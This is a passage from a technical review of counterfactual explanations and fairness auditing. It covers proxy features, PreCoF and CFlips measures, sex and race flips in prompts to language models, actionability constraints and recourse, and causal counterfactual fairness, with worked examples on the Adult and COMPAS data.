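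Papantonis and Belle then required the test score to stay above 25. The new counterfactual made the student black and put his grade average below 1.95. Their method finds the exact smallest change, so the change of race should have been needed to change the prediction. The trees in the forest supported this. For students with grade averages below 3, they found six paths that led to a pass for white men and only one for black students.

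The training data was a likely source of the model's bias. White students outnumbered black students by about 21 to 1, and 96.7 percent of the white men had passed, compared with 77.8 percent of the black men. Among men with a grade average of 3 and test scores below 19.5, half of the white students had passed and none of the black students had.

Their COMPAS example gives clearer evidence because the second counterfactual changes only the person's sex. A decision tree predicted a low risk score for a 33-year-old white man with two prior crimes and no juvenile felonies. The first counterfactual gave him a juvenile felony, which raised the prediction to high. When juvenile felonies were held at zero, the generator changed his sex instead, and the prediction again became high. The first counterfactual did not reveal that the tree would predict a higher risk for a woman with the same record.

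Both examples start from a favourable decision and look for changes that would make it unfavourable, while a rejected applicant would ask the opposite. An auditor may therefore need to examine counterfactuals for the people a model favours as well as those it rejects. The examples also show the value of testing the protected attribute directly rather than relying on a generator to include it in a counterfactual. A developer can make a model's explanations look fair when the model is not.

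### Proxies

The other reason concerns models that don't take the protected attribute as an input. Flipping sex can't change the decision of a model that never receives it, but the model can still use a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) lists education, diet, pet ownership and smoking habits as possible proxies for age. The best-known proxy is the American postcode, which lenders used as a stand-in for race in redlining.

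Removing every feature that correlates with a protected attribute is rarely practical. Goethals and colleagues note that in some datasets every feature correlates with one, and that some features are too informative to remove. Field of study, for instance, correlates with sex, but an employer hiring an engineer needs to know what applicants studied.

Explicit bias is the direct use of a protected attribute. Implicit bias arises when a seemingly neutral feature puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. To find the features responsible for implicit bias, PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness) first trains the model without the protected attribute. It then takes everyone the model rejects and changes their features one at a time, trying a fixed list of values for each. For a numeric feature, the list contains the values that divide the data into tenths, and for a categorical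 one, it contains up to ten of the most common values.

Let $R_s$ be the rejected members of the protected group $s$, and let $R_s^{(j)}$ be those among them whom a change in feature $j$ alone would get accepted. With $ns$ for the other group,

$$\text{CoF}(j,s)=\frac{|R_s^{(j)}|}{|R_s|},\qquad \text{PreCoF}(j)=\text{CoF}(j,s)-\text{CoF}(j,ns)$$

If being taller would have got all of 100 rejected women hired but only 10 of 100 rejected men, the PreCoF of height is 100 − 10, or 90 percentage points. The feature with the highest PreCoF most distinguishes the explanations given to the protected group. The procedure tries every feature, so its result does not depend on which explanation a generator returns first.

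Goethals and colleagues illustrate the calculation with ten imaginary pupils, five girls and five boys. The model predicts that a pupil will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls and three boys will fail.

| Pupils predicted to fail | School | IQ | Single change that gives a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| four girls | School 2 | high | school |
| one boy | School 2 | high | school |
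| one boy | School 1 | low | IQ |
| one boy | School 2 | low | none |

Changing the school would help 4/4 of these girls and 1/3 of these boys, so school has a PreCoF of 2/3. IQ has a PreCoF of 0 − 1/3, or −1/3. The result points to a real problem in the example, because three of the five girls actually pass but the model predicts a pass for only one, and it makes no such error for the boys.

The pupils' hobbies correlate with sex more strongly than their schools do, since only girls dance and only boys play football. Hobby still gets a PreCoF of zero, because the model doesn't use it. An older measure compares girls and boys who share the same value of a feature to estimate how much of the gap between the sexes that feature explains. By this measure, hobby explains the entire gap. PreCoF was designed to avoid that mistake by identifying what would change the model's decision.

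### What takes over when sex is removed

On the Adult data, Goethals and colleagues retrained the random forest without sex, and marital status then had the highest PreCoF. Rejected women were much more likely than rejected men to get an explanation that changed their marital status to "married to a civilian spouse" or their household role to "husband". Only men in the data have that role, so the explanation "if you had been a husband" comes close to "if you had been a man", even though sex was not an input to the model.

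The team then removed marital status as well. The table gives the shares of men and women that each forest placed in the higher income class. The gap between these shares is the departure from demographic parity.

| Features removed | Men | Women | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.242 | 0.073 | 0.170 | 86.28% |
| sex | 0.242 | 0.071 | 0.171 | 86.23% |
| sex and marital status | 0.236 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 86.30% |

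Removing sex ended explanations such as "if you had been a man" but left the gap almost unchanged. The direct use of sex that had produced the 13 explanations therefore accounted for hardly any of the gap. Removing marital status as well did little more, which is not surprising because the third model still included the household feature. Accuracy also barely changed, which suggests that the remaining features could replace nearly everything the forest had learned from the two removed.

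Removing a proxy can work better where fewer features overlap. On data about young offenders in Catalonia, PreCoF identified national group as the main proxy for being a foreigner. The gap between foreigners and locals was 0.119 in the model without foreign status. When Goethals and colleagues also removed national group, the gap fell to 0.010 and accuracy dropped from 72.4 to 70.8 percent.

Explicit and implicit bias can point in opposite directions. In a model of school performance with sex as an input, three boys would have got a better prediction as girls, and no girl would have got one as a boy. On their own, these flips suggest that the model disadvantaged boys. But it predicted good results for fewer girls than boys, although the girls had higher average marks. More girls attended the weaker of two schools, and the model relied heavily on the school. Without sex as an input, the gap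 grew from 0.043 to 0.115.

PreCoF can also miss bias because it changes one feature at a time and finds no explanation for people who need two changes. On COMPAS data, Goethals and colleagues found that every feature appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African-American. The rejected African-American defendants were on average further from the threshold, and a single change was less often enough for them. PreCoF therefore identified no feature as a disadvantage for African-American defendants, even though they were worse off in this respect.

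A high PreCoF also does not show whether using a feature is wrong. An employer may have good reason to consider height when hiring firefighters, but has little reason to when hiring a chief executive. A neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate. Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to judge whether marital status is a reasonable basis for predicting income.

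### Moving a record towards the other sex

PreCoF looks for a single responsible feature. A combination of features can also reveal a person's sex, even when each of them says little about it. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness Under Unawareness*, therefore train a second model to guess a person's sex from the features that the first model uses to decide. They generate counterfactuals for each rejected person and ask the second model whether the changed record looks like that of a man or a woman. For $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ of a record $x$, their measure is

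$$\text{CFlips}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_s(c_i)\neq f_s(x)\bigr]$$

where $f_s$ is the model that guesses sex and the bracket counts 1 if the guess changes. A woman whose 100 counterfactuals include 80 that look male has a CFlips of 0.8. The measure says that a model treats the groups alike if the average is the same for rejected women and rejected men.

Cornacchia and colleagues removed sex and marital status from the Adult data, but a second model could still predict a person's sex with about 85 percent accuracy. They tested seven ordinary types of decision model, generating 100 DiCE counterfactuals for each rejected person. With genetic search, the second model classified 77 to 81 percent of the women's counterfactuals as male, but only 7 to 10 percent of the men's as female. When DiCE instead picked counterfactuals from real records in the data, the figures were 84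 to 86 percent for women and 7 to 9 percent for men.

Cornacchia and colleagues read such differences as evidence of bias, arguing that women have to take on the characteristics of men to get a favourable decision. That describes the records fairly, but the differences could also come from the base rates. Men make up 68 percent of the Adult data and are about 20 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income, so about 85 percent of the high earners are men. A search that picked high earners at random would turn about 85 percent of women's records into men's and about 15 percent of men's into women's. The second strategy produced almost exactly this figure for women.

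Even a perfect predictor of income would show a large difference on this test, because most of the people it accepts would be men. The result shows that the model's favourable side is mostly male, but not whether the model adds to the inequality already in the data. The gap of 0.17 in the random forest's predictions raises the same question, since the gap in actual incomes is 0.20.

In a stricter version of the experiment, Cornacchia and colleagues kept only six features: education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, and capital gains and losses. The guesses about sex were right about 74 percent of the time, not far above the 68 percent from always guessing "man". For one neural network, longer hours and more education were the changes most strongly associated with a shift towards guessing "man", and clerical work was associated with a shift away from it. These features may act as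 proxies for sex, but they are also ordinary reasons for earning more.

The choice of generator mattered more in this version. For a logistic regression, genetic search moved 57 percent of women's counterfactuals to the male side and 17 percent of men's to the female side. The strategy that picks real records moved 20 percent of women's and 28 percent of men's, so the same model appears to favour men under genetic search but women under this strategy.

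The measure can also rank models differently than equal opportunity does. On the larger set of features, a random forest had an equal opportunity gap of 0.02, but 81 percent of women's counterfactuals changed sides, compared with 8 percent of men's. A model trained to hide sex had more similar rates, 43 percent for women and 35 percent for men, but a larger equal opportunity gap of 0.14.

### Flipping sex and race in prompts to language models

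Feature flips also work on language models, whose input is a description of the person instead of a row of entries. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) used a fixed template to turn 5,000 records from each dataset into short texts. They wrote two versions of each text. The Adult versions differed only in the person's sex and the matching pronouns, and the COMPAS versions only in whether the defendant was white or non-white. They left race out of the Adult texts and sex out of the COMPAS texts.

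Three open-weight models then predicted whether the person earns more than $50,000, or whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The table gives the share of pairs in which the two versions got different answers. The last column covers the pairs that got different answers only after reasoning. Its first number counts the pairs in which the man or white defendant got the "yes", and its second counts those in which the woman or non-white defendant did.

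| Data | Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Direction of new flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 7.9% | 186 / 176 |
| Adult | QwQ-32B | 3.2% | 9.0% | 231 / 212 |
| Adult | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.0% | 13.3% | 337 / 309 |
| COMPAS | Qwen3-32B | 2.9% | 6.9% | 170 / 174 |
| COMPAS | QwQ-32B | 0.3% | 7.0% | 82 / 269 |
| COMPAS | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 12.5% | 63 / 116 |

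Reasoning increased the number of flips in every case. Across these datasets and a third on credit card defaults, it created more than five times as many flips as it removed. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller tests with models from Google and Meta.

The low rates for direct answers are partly misleading, because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot produce a flip. QwQ-32B answered "no" to both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 COMPAS texts. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined to answer most of the COMPAS questions directly, so its direct-answer figures for COMPAS come from only 1,430 pairs.

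On the Adult data, the new flips went almost equally in both directions, with 52 percent across the three models favouring the man, a split that could easily arise by chance. The share of "yes" answers when everyone was described as a man was within one percentage point of the share when everyone was described as a woman. The models seem to be sensitive to the wording without consistently preferring one sex. Random sampling can't have caused the flips, because the setup always picks the most probable next word, but a different pronoun may still change the reasoning that follows. Changing an irrelevant detail in the same texts would show how many flips occur without any change of sex.

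Pan and colleagues argue that balanced flips are still a form of bias, which a group average hides. This is true for the individual, since a woman who would have received a different answer as a man has a valid complaint, even if some man has the opposite one. An auditor also can't dismiss these cases as near the threshold, because reasoning widened the average difference in the probability of "yes" within the newly flipped pairs from 0.02 to 0.84 across the three datasets.

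On the COMPAS data, two of the three models showed a consistent direction. Of QwQ-32B's 351 new flips, 269 predicted reoffending only for the non-white version of the defendant, as did 116 of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 179. Qwen3-32B's flips split almost evenly, 174 to 170, so changing race on the same records points to a systematic disadvantage for non-white defendants in one model and to little more than instability in another.

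## Immutable, actionable and plausible changes

An auditor can learn that a model discriminates by flipping a defendant's race, but the defendant can't act on the result. Developers who want counterfactuals to serve as advice therefore restrict the generator to actionable changes that leave immutable features alone and produce a plausible record.

An immutable feature is one that the person cannot change at all, such as place of birth. An actionable change is one that the person could make themselves, such as working longer hours. Some features change without being actionable. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, give the example of a currency's value, which can affect a loan decision but that applicants cannot change.

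A counterfactual is plausible if the changed record resembles those of real people. Changing the race of a black defendant with 10 prior offences to white gives a plausible record, because plenty of white defendants have 10 priors, but the change is not actionable. Someone could earn a doctorate and then work 90 hours a week as a cleaner, but that change is implausible because hardly anyone has such a record.

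An attribute is protected if law or ethics restricts how the decision-maker may use it, and immutable if the person cannot change it. Race is both. A past offence is immutable, but the law lets courts take it into account. Marital status is protected under American credit law, which bars lenders from discriminating by it, even though people can marry and divorce.

### Hard cases in the two datasets

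| Feature | Protected | How the value can change | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex | yes | developers treat both as fixed | no |
| Native country | yes, as national origin | not at all | no |
| Age | yes | rises, never falls | no |
| Marital status | in some areas of law | in several directions | partly, but not reasonable advice |
| Education | no | rises, never falls | yes, over years |
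| Weekly hours | no | up or down | usually |
| Prior offences | no | rises, never falls | only in the wrong direction |
| Current charge | no | by a prosecutor's decision | no |

Age is difficult because it changes, but not through anything the person does. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a software library for comparing generators, fixes age, sex and race on the Adult data but only sex and race on the COMPAS data. Virgolin and Fracaros let age rise but not fall. In a recidivism dataset, they also allow for court delays that leave a defendant up to two years older than assumed in the counterfactual.

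Marital status can change, but often not by one person's choice. Virgolin and Fracaros name proposals, divorce and death as causes. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) lists being married among the features that developers should not treat as actionable. Even if a person could marry, a lender should not advise them to.

A person's level of education can rise but not fall, which is why Ustun and colleagues call a feature like holding a doctorate conditionally immutable. Gaining a degree also takes time. In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a model predicts that a man between 40 and 59 will default on his loan next month, and one of the suggested changes includes a graduate degree. He could not earn one in a month. Karimi and colleagues read the suggestion as sending the bank proof of a degree, which helps only if he already has one.

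*ElliCE* counts historical records and demographic characteristics as immutable. Prior offences are historical records, so a woman cannot act on DiCE's suggestion that she remove all 10 of hers. The change can still be a useful test of the model. Ustun and colleagues argue that defendants should be able to reverse a prediction of reoffending by "clearing their criminal history", because otherwise a model that uses age and criminal history would flag some people solely for their age.

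Authors also use "plausible" in different senses. Karimi and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if every value has the right type and lies within the range seen in the data, and if only actionable features change. They check each feature separately, so a 17-year-old with a doctorate could count as plausible. *ACE* (2025) treats actionability as a separate requirement and measures plausibility with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours. A record that is too isolated gets an infinite penalty.

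### How constraints enter the search

The simplest constraints apply to one feature at a time. Karimi and colleagues freeze feature $j$ by adding the condition $x'_j=x_j$ to the logical formula that their solver must satisfy, where $x_j$ is the person's value and $x'_j$ is the changed value. The condition $x'_j\ge x_j$ lets the feature rise but not fall.

A generator that adjusts the record in small steps can freeze a feature by setting its gradient to zero. *RealAC* (2025) does this with a list that has a 1 for every feature that is immutable or that the user doesn't want to change. When a feature has a permitted range, *ElliCE* moves any value outside the range back into it.

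Keeping immutable features fixed is harder for generators that choose among real records, because few people may share all of someone's immutable features. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) adapts one such generator, WhatIf, for insurance pricing. The search keeps only people who match the customer exactly on immutable categories and closely on immutable numbers. It then copies the customer's own immutable numbers into the chosen record and checks that the prediction still changes. If nobody matches on all the immutable categories, the search accepts those who match on the most, so the explanation can change a category that should have stayed fixed.

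Ustun and colleagues gather all the constraints on a person into an action set, $A(x)$, which contains every change open to someone with record $x$. They then solve

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

where $a$ lists the amount by which each feature changes and $+1$ is the favourable decision. For an immutable feature, the only permitted amount is zero. For a doctorate, coded as 0 or 1, the permitted amounts are 0 and 1 for people without one and only 0 for people who have one. The method works for linear models and passes the problem to an integer programming solver. The solver returns either the cheapest sufficient action or a proof that none exists. A search that simply fails to find a counterfactual proves nothing, because it may have missed one.

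Other constraints link features to each other. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) requires that a person who marries is no longer single, and that a person who gains two years of account history also becomes two years older. A person cannot act on age directly, but it still rises as a consequence of other actions.

Many generators violate even simple constraints. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted violations on the Adult data, where age, sex and race were supposed to stay fixed. For a neural network, the method of Wachter and colleagues, which has no way to freeze a feature, averaged 0.83 violations. DiCE can freeze features but still averaged 0.17. A method that uses a generative model to steer counterfactuals towards realistic records averaged 1.82, the worst result in the comparison.

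### How often the nearest change involves age

Karimi and colleagues measured the effect of preventing their generator, MACE, from changing age. They trained a random forest on the Adult data and found the nearest counterfactual for each of 500 people whom the model placed in the lower income class. For everyone whose counterfactual had a different age, they repeated the search with age fixed. In a separate run, they repeated it for those whose counterfactual was younger, forbidding only reductions in age. The table shows how often age changed and how much further away the new counterfactuals were on average.

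| What the distance measures | Age changed | Added distance with age frozen | Age reduced | Added distance with reductions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 13.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Average change | 20.4% | 100.3% | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 13.9% |

The 84.4 percent figure overstates how much the forest relies on age. Only the largest change counts toward the distance, so the search can make a smaller change to age without needing to and without increasing the distance. Some of the age changes did matter, since freezing age increased the distance by a third on average.

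The average change is a better guide because every alteration adds to it, so the nearest counterfactual changes age only if that shortens the distance. On this measure, age changed for about 102 of the 500 people, and freezing it doubled the distance on average. A few people may account for much of that increase. On the range scale, ageing by a year or two is tiny compared with changing occupation, so replacing an age change with an occupation change makes the distance many times larger.

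When distance is measured as the number of changed features, the counterfactuals changed age for 66 people. With age frozen, eight of them needed only a different occupation and 19 needed only different capital gains. The distance for these 27 people stayed the same, so their original counterfactuals must have changed only age, and a different age alone would have reversed the forest's decision.

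Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions are strongly correlated with age, and note that law and society often consider this unfair. The experiment supports their claim about the model, but it is harder to say whether relying on age is unfair here, because people tend to earn more as they gain experience.

A rule that only forbids lowering a person's age would leave most of the age changes in place. Across the three measures, 27 to 41 percent of the changes made the person younger, and the rest made them older. The rule would allow "If you had been 15 years older", but a person can't act on that.

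Karimi and colleagues ran the same test on a simpler method that returns the nearest real record with the other decision. The returned record differed in age for 79 to 96 percent of people, depending on the distance measure, because the nearest such person is seldom exactly the same age. Holding age fixed increased the distance by 51 to 246 percent. Using only real records ensures that the changes are plausible, but leaves few candidates once other constraints apply.

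### New degrees without new birthdays

Freezing features one at a time can't prevent combinations of changes that make no sense. Mothilal and colleagues therefore tested a filter that removes DiCE's infeasible explanations after the search. On the Adult data, the filter requires that anyone who gains a higher level of education also gets older, and that nobody's education level falls.

Nearly 80 percent of the explanations changed education, and more than a third of these broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without adding any years. Among people who already had a master's, doctorate or professional degree, almost half of the changes to education were infeasible, and many lowered the person's degree.

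One explanation for the unmarried 22-year-old woman gives her a professional degree while she is still 22, so it fails the filter. Another gives her a master's degree at 65 and passes. The first rule checks only that age rises, so a doctorate earned in one year would also pass.

The rule linking education to age also conflicts with freezing age. If age cannot change and every new degree requires a higher age, no new degree is possible. A generator meant to give advice would have to let age increase by however long the other changes take, as Kothari and colleagues do with account history. Mothilal and colleagues say it would be more efficient to build such rules into the search. A filter applied after the search can only discard explanations, so it may leave a person with none even when a feasible one exists.

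### What freezing hides from an auditor

Freezing protected attributes prevents explanations that imply people should have been younger, white or male, but it doesn't change how the model treats them. Suppose a bank used the random forest from the MACE experiment and sent each rejected applicant the nearest counterfactual, measured by average change. Without constraints, about one letter in five would mention age. If age were frozen, none would, and a journalist who collected the letters would find no sign that age affected the decisions.

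An audit for bias must allow protected attributes to change. PreCoF, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes it, tests for explicit bias by looking for counterfactuals that change only the protected attribute, and a search that holds that attribute fixed cannot find them. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes DiCE and similar methods as tools for recourse rather than for auditing fairness. Mothilal and colleagues, however, recommend DiCE's explanations both to people affected by a decision and to people who check models for bias.

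One option is to give the applicant advice generated with the constraints on and the auditor counterfactuals generated with them off. The same generator could easily do both runs. The auditor would also learn more from comparing the runs than from either alone, because the difference shows what the frozen feature contributes. CERTIFAI's test works this way, and Ustun and colleagues propose the same kind of comparison with two action sets, one that freezes a feature and one that lets it change.

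The reply holds only if an auditor exists and can query the model. Often the institution that made the decision also decides who sees which output, and the rejected applicant may be the only person with a reason to complain. The constrained version gives an applicant no grounds to contest a decision that depended on a protected attribute. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Austrian credit case also makes it harder to justify leaving such information out, because the ruling isn't limited to changes the customer could make.

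Alongside its advice on what to change, the institution could tell applicants whether the decision would have been different with another entry for race, sex or age. This takes only a few extra queries to the model and doesn't suggest that applicants change those attributes. It would miss the effects of proxies and combinations of features, so it could not replace an audit.

Freezing a feature also protects recipients less if its proxies can still change. Pawelczyk and colleagues froze sex on the Adult data but reduced the household feature to "husband" and "non-husband" and let it vary. A woman could still receive an explanation that required her to be a husband. A list of frozen features therefore has to include proxies, but the explanations reveal less about the model as the list grows.

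*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead of the explanation. During training, the method generates counterfactuals and penalises the model if they don't resemble real members of the favourable class. It drops this penalty for immutable features, so the model learns to rely more on features that people can change. The paper proves that the model becomes less sensitive to the immutable feature relative to the others, assuming that the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each class. The Adult data violate that assumption because sex and household role are strongly linked. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the model stops relying on the immutable feature entirely.

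### People left with no recourse

Under realistic constraints, some people cannot get a favourable decision whatever they do. Kothari and colleagues call this a fixed prediction and illustrate it with an invented lender that knows only whether an applicant has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes but not back.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Defaulted | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
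|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approve |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approve |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approve |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | reject |

The most accurate model rejects the 42 people in the last row, who have no change left to make. Fifteen of them would have repaid. A generator without constraints would give them counterfactuals in which they were under 60 or had never applied before.

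To find such people in real data, Kothari and colleagues list every record that a person could reach and run the model on each one. If all of them get the unfavourable decision, the person has no recourse. The method works with any model but only with discrete features, so they first divide numerical features such as income into bands. They tested it on three credit datasets, using only constraints that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and a ban on changing protected attributes. The table shows the share of rejected people who had no recourse.

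| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These shares are probably too low for real applicants, who also face personal constraints such as illness or caring for children. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that the audit can show that a model gives some people decisions they cannot change, but cannot certify that it doesn't.

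Ordinary generators often don't detect the problem. For the boosted trees on the home equity data, DiCE gave 42.1 percent of rejected people a change that broke a constraint and found no change for another 42.7 percent. Only about 15 percent received a change they could make, although such a change existed for 78 percent. Enforcing only simple constraints also makes recourse look more common than it is. When the method of Ustun and colleagues enforced only whole-number values and one-way changes for the logistic regression, about 99 percent of rejected people seemed to have recourse, but only 77.8 percent did.

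This test did not include Adult or COMPAS, but the features used for COMPAS show whether defendants have recourse. The models that Mothilal and colleagues trained on COMPAS use only five features, none of which defendants can improve through their own actions. Ustun and colleagues point out that a classifier using only immutable features denies recourse to everyone it rejects, so nobody flagged by these COMPAS models has recourse, except perhaps by growing older. Benchmarks can still report success on COMPAS if they hold only race and sex fixed and let the number of priors fall. The version of Adult used by Mothilal and colleagues has eight features and allows more recourse, since people can at least try to change their hours, education, occupation and type of employer.

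Kothari and colleagues note that content moderation should produce fixed predictions, so that people can't evade a filter by changing superficial details. In lending, however, fixed predictions can do lasting harm. A lender learns only whether approved applicants repay, so a person whom the model always rejects never gets the chance to show that they would.

*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the check for recourse from individuals to whole regions of possible records. A region is confined if nobody in it has recourse. Developers can look for such regions before deploying a model, and auditors can use them to look for discrimination. The constraints on changes are therefore useful in an audit, because an auditor can check whether a confined region contains mostly members of one protected group.

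Developers can often reduce the number of people without recourse with little loss in performance. On the home equity data, the boosted trees and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, but the share of rejected applicants without recourse was 9 percentage points higher for the forest. Ustun and colleagues found something similar with credit card data on 30,000 people. They held features such as age and marital status fixed and allowed education only to increase. Models trained to use fewer features made about as many errors as the others but left some people without recourse.

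Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest recording whether the person has defaulted recently instead, so that an old default eventually stops counting against them. A recidivism model could likewise count only prior offences from the last few years.

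## What it would mean to have had another race or sex

A bank can run a rejected applicant's file through its model again with only the entry for race changed and tell her whether the decision changes. This feature flip doesn't show what would have happened had she been born white, though she may take it that way. She might then have gone to another school, lived in another district and earned a different income, so her file would differ in many places. The causal counterfactual is the file she would have had with another race or sex, including every change that follows from it.

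An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the police patrol one racial group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that every member of the group has two more recorded priors than their conduct alone would have produced. A model uses only recorded priors and flags anyone with more than 4. One member of the group, whose conduct alone would have produced 3 priors, has 5 on file, so the model flags them.

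| Record | Group | Conduct | Recorded priors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | heavily policed | 3 | 5 | flagged |
| Feature flip | lightly policed | 3 | 5 | flagged |
| Causal counterfactual | lightly policed | 3 | 3 | not flagged |

Flipping this person's race doesn't change the model's prediction, because race isn't an input and the flip leaves recorded priors, which act as a proxy for race, unchanged. An auditor who only flipped race would find no fault with the model, even though it flags this person because of the extra patrols.

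The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the developer corrects the model by subtracting 2 from the priors of everyone in the heavily policed group. The person's 5 recorded priors now count as 3, so the model clears the person, as it would have if they had belonged to the other group. But the corrected model needs the person's group as an input. If an auditor flips that entry and leaves the 5 recorded priors alone, the deduction disappears and the model flags the person. The corrected model therefore favours the heavily policed group when judged by the flip, but treats people with the same conduct alike when judged by the causal counterfactual.

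### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the causal question into a criterion for models. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They write this as

$$P\bigl(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the protected attribute could take. $A$ is the protected attribute, with the actual value $a$, and $X$ stands for the other features. $U$ stands for background factors, such as conduct in the example, which help to produce the record but are missing from it. The subscript $A\leftarrow a'$ means that the attribute takes the value $a'$ and the consequences follow. The person's actual record appears after the bar on both sides, because both sides concern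 the same person.

Kusner and colleagues calculate the counterfactual in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Abduction works backwards from the actual record to the background factors. From 5 priors and membership of the heavily policed group, it follows that the person's conduct is 3.
- Action replaces the person's group with the other one, whatever normally determines it.
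- Prediction recalculates everything that depends on the group and keeps the conduct at 3. The person now has 3 priors, and the model clears them.

The original model therefore fails the criterion. With real data, abduction usually yields a range of possible values and their probabilities rather than a single number, so the formula compares probabilities.

A model can fail the criterion because its developer left race out. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race satisfies the criterion, because it can separate the preference for red linked to aggressive driving from the preference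 linked to race.

The surest way to make a model counterfactually fair is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but few datasets have many such features. In the Adult data, sex plausibly affects marital status, occupation and weekly hours, which leaves little besides age and native country. Kusner and colleagues therefore try to estimate background factors and predict from those.

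"Counterfactual Fairness" applies this idea to the law school data, assuming that race and sex affect college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year law school grades. One of its models includes a hidden variable, knowledge, which affects all three results and which race and sex do not affect. Another predicts each student's college grades and exam score from race and sex, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted results. Both were somewhat less accurate than models that were not designed to be fair in this sense. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 with every feature included, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 for the model that uses the differences and 0.929 for the one that uses knowledge.

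Kusner and colleagues then generated records for the same students with another race and gave them to the two ordinary models. Both models' predictions shifted, though less for the one without race as an input. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions, because the fitted causal model contained almost no effect of sex on grades or exam scores. They treated that causal model as true throughout the test, so the result depends on whether the assumption about knowledge is correct.

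The criterion may also be nearly equivalent to an older one, demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that a counterfactually fair algorithm always satisfies demographic parity. In the law school model, this follows because knowledge is assumed to have the same distribution in every group, so predictions that depend only on knowledge do too. Rosenblatt also shows that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple benchmark methods were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness.

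*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. Unmodified demographic parity gives individuals little protection because a model can satisfy it while choosing well in one group and badly in the other, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out.

### What the data leave open

The three steps require a causal model, which has a graph, whose arrows show which variables affect which others, and equations that describe those effects. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not identify the right set.

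Suppose that in the lightly policed group half the people have 3 recorded priors and half have 5, while in the heavily policed group half have 5 and half have 7. Heavy policing may add two priors to everyone's record, or it may add four for people who would have had 3 and none for people who would have had 5. Even an experiment that assigned patrols at random would produce the same figures in both cases. The table shows what each case implies for people in the heavily policed group.

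| What heavy policing does | Someone with 5 priors would have had | Someone with 7 priors would have had |
|---|---|---|
| adds two to every record | 3, not flagged | 5, flagged |
| adds four to half the records | 5, flagged | 3, not flagged |

Both rows have the same group totals, but the patrols harmed different people in each. Anyone who tells a particular defendant what would have happened to them therefore has to choose between the rows on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the police work. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating causal models as provisional, and they point to a method for making a predictor approximately fair under several models at once when experts disagree about the causes.

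The outcome a model learns to predict can have the same defect as its inputs. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where areas with more police have more arrests. The fairness criterion called equal opportunity compares people with the same recorded outcome, so it cannot correct for arrests produced by heavier policing. The COMPAS data also use arrests as the label.

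### Matching people across groups

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, do without a causal graph. They pair the women in a dataset with men and compare the model's decisions on the two members of each pair. Of all the possible ways to pair them up, they look for the one with the smallest average distance between partners,

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\bigl(x_i,f(x_i)\bigr)$$

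where $x_i$ is a woman's record, $f(x_i)$ is the record of her male counterpart and $c$ is the distance, for which they use the square of the $L_1$ distance. Mathematicians call the solution an optimal transport map. For large datasets, Black and colleagues approximate it with a GAN that turns women's records into records typical of men.

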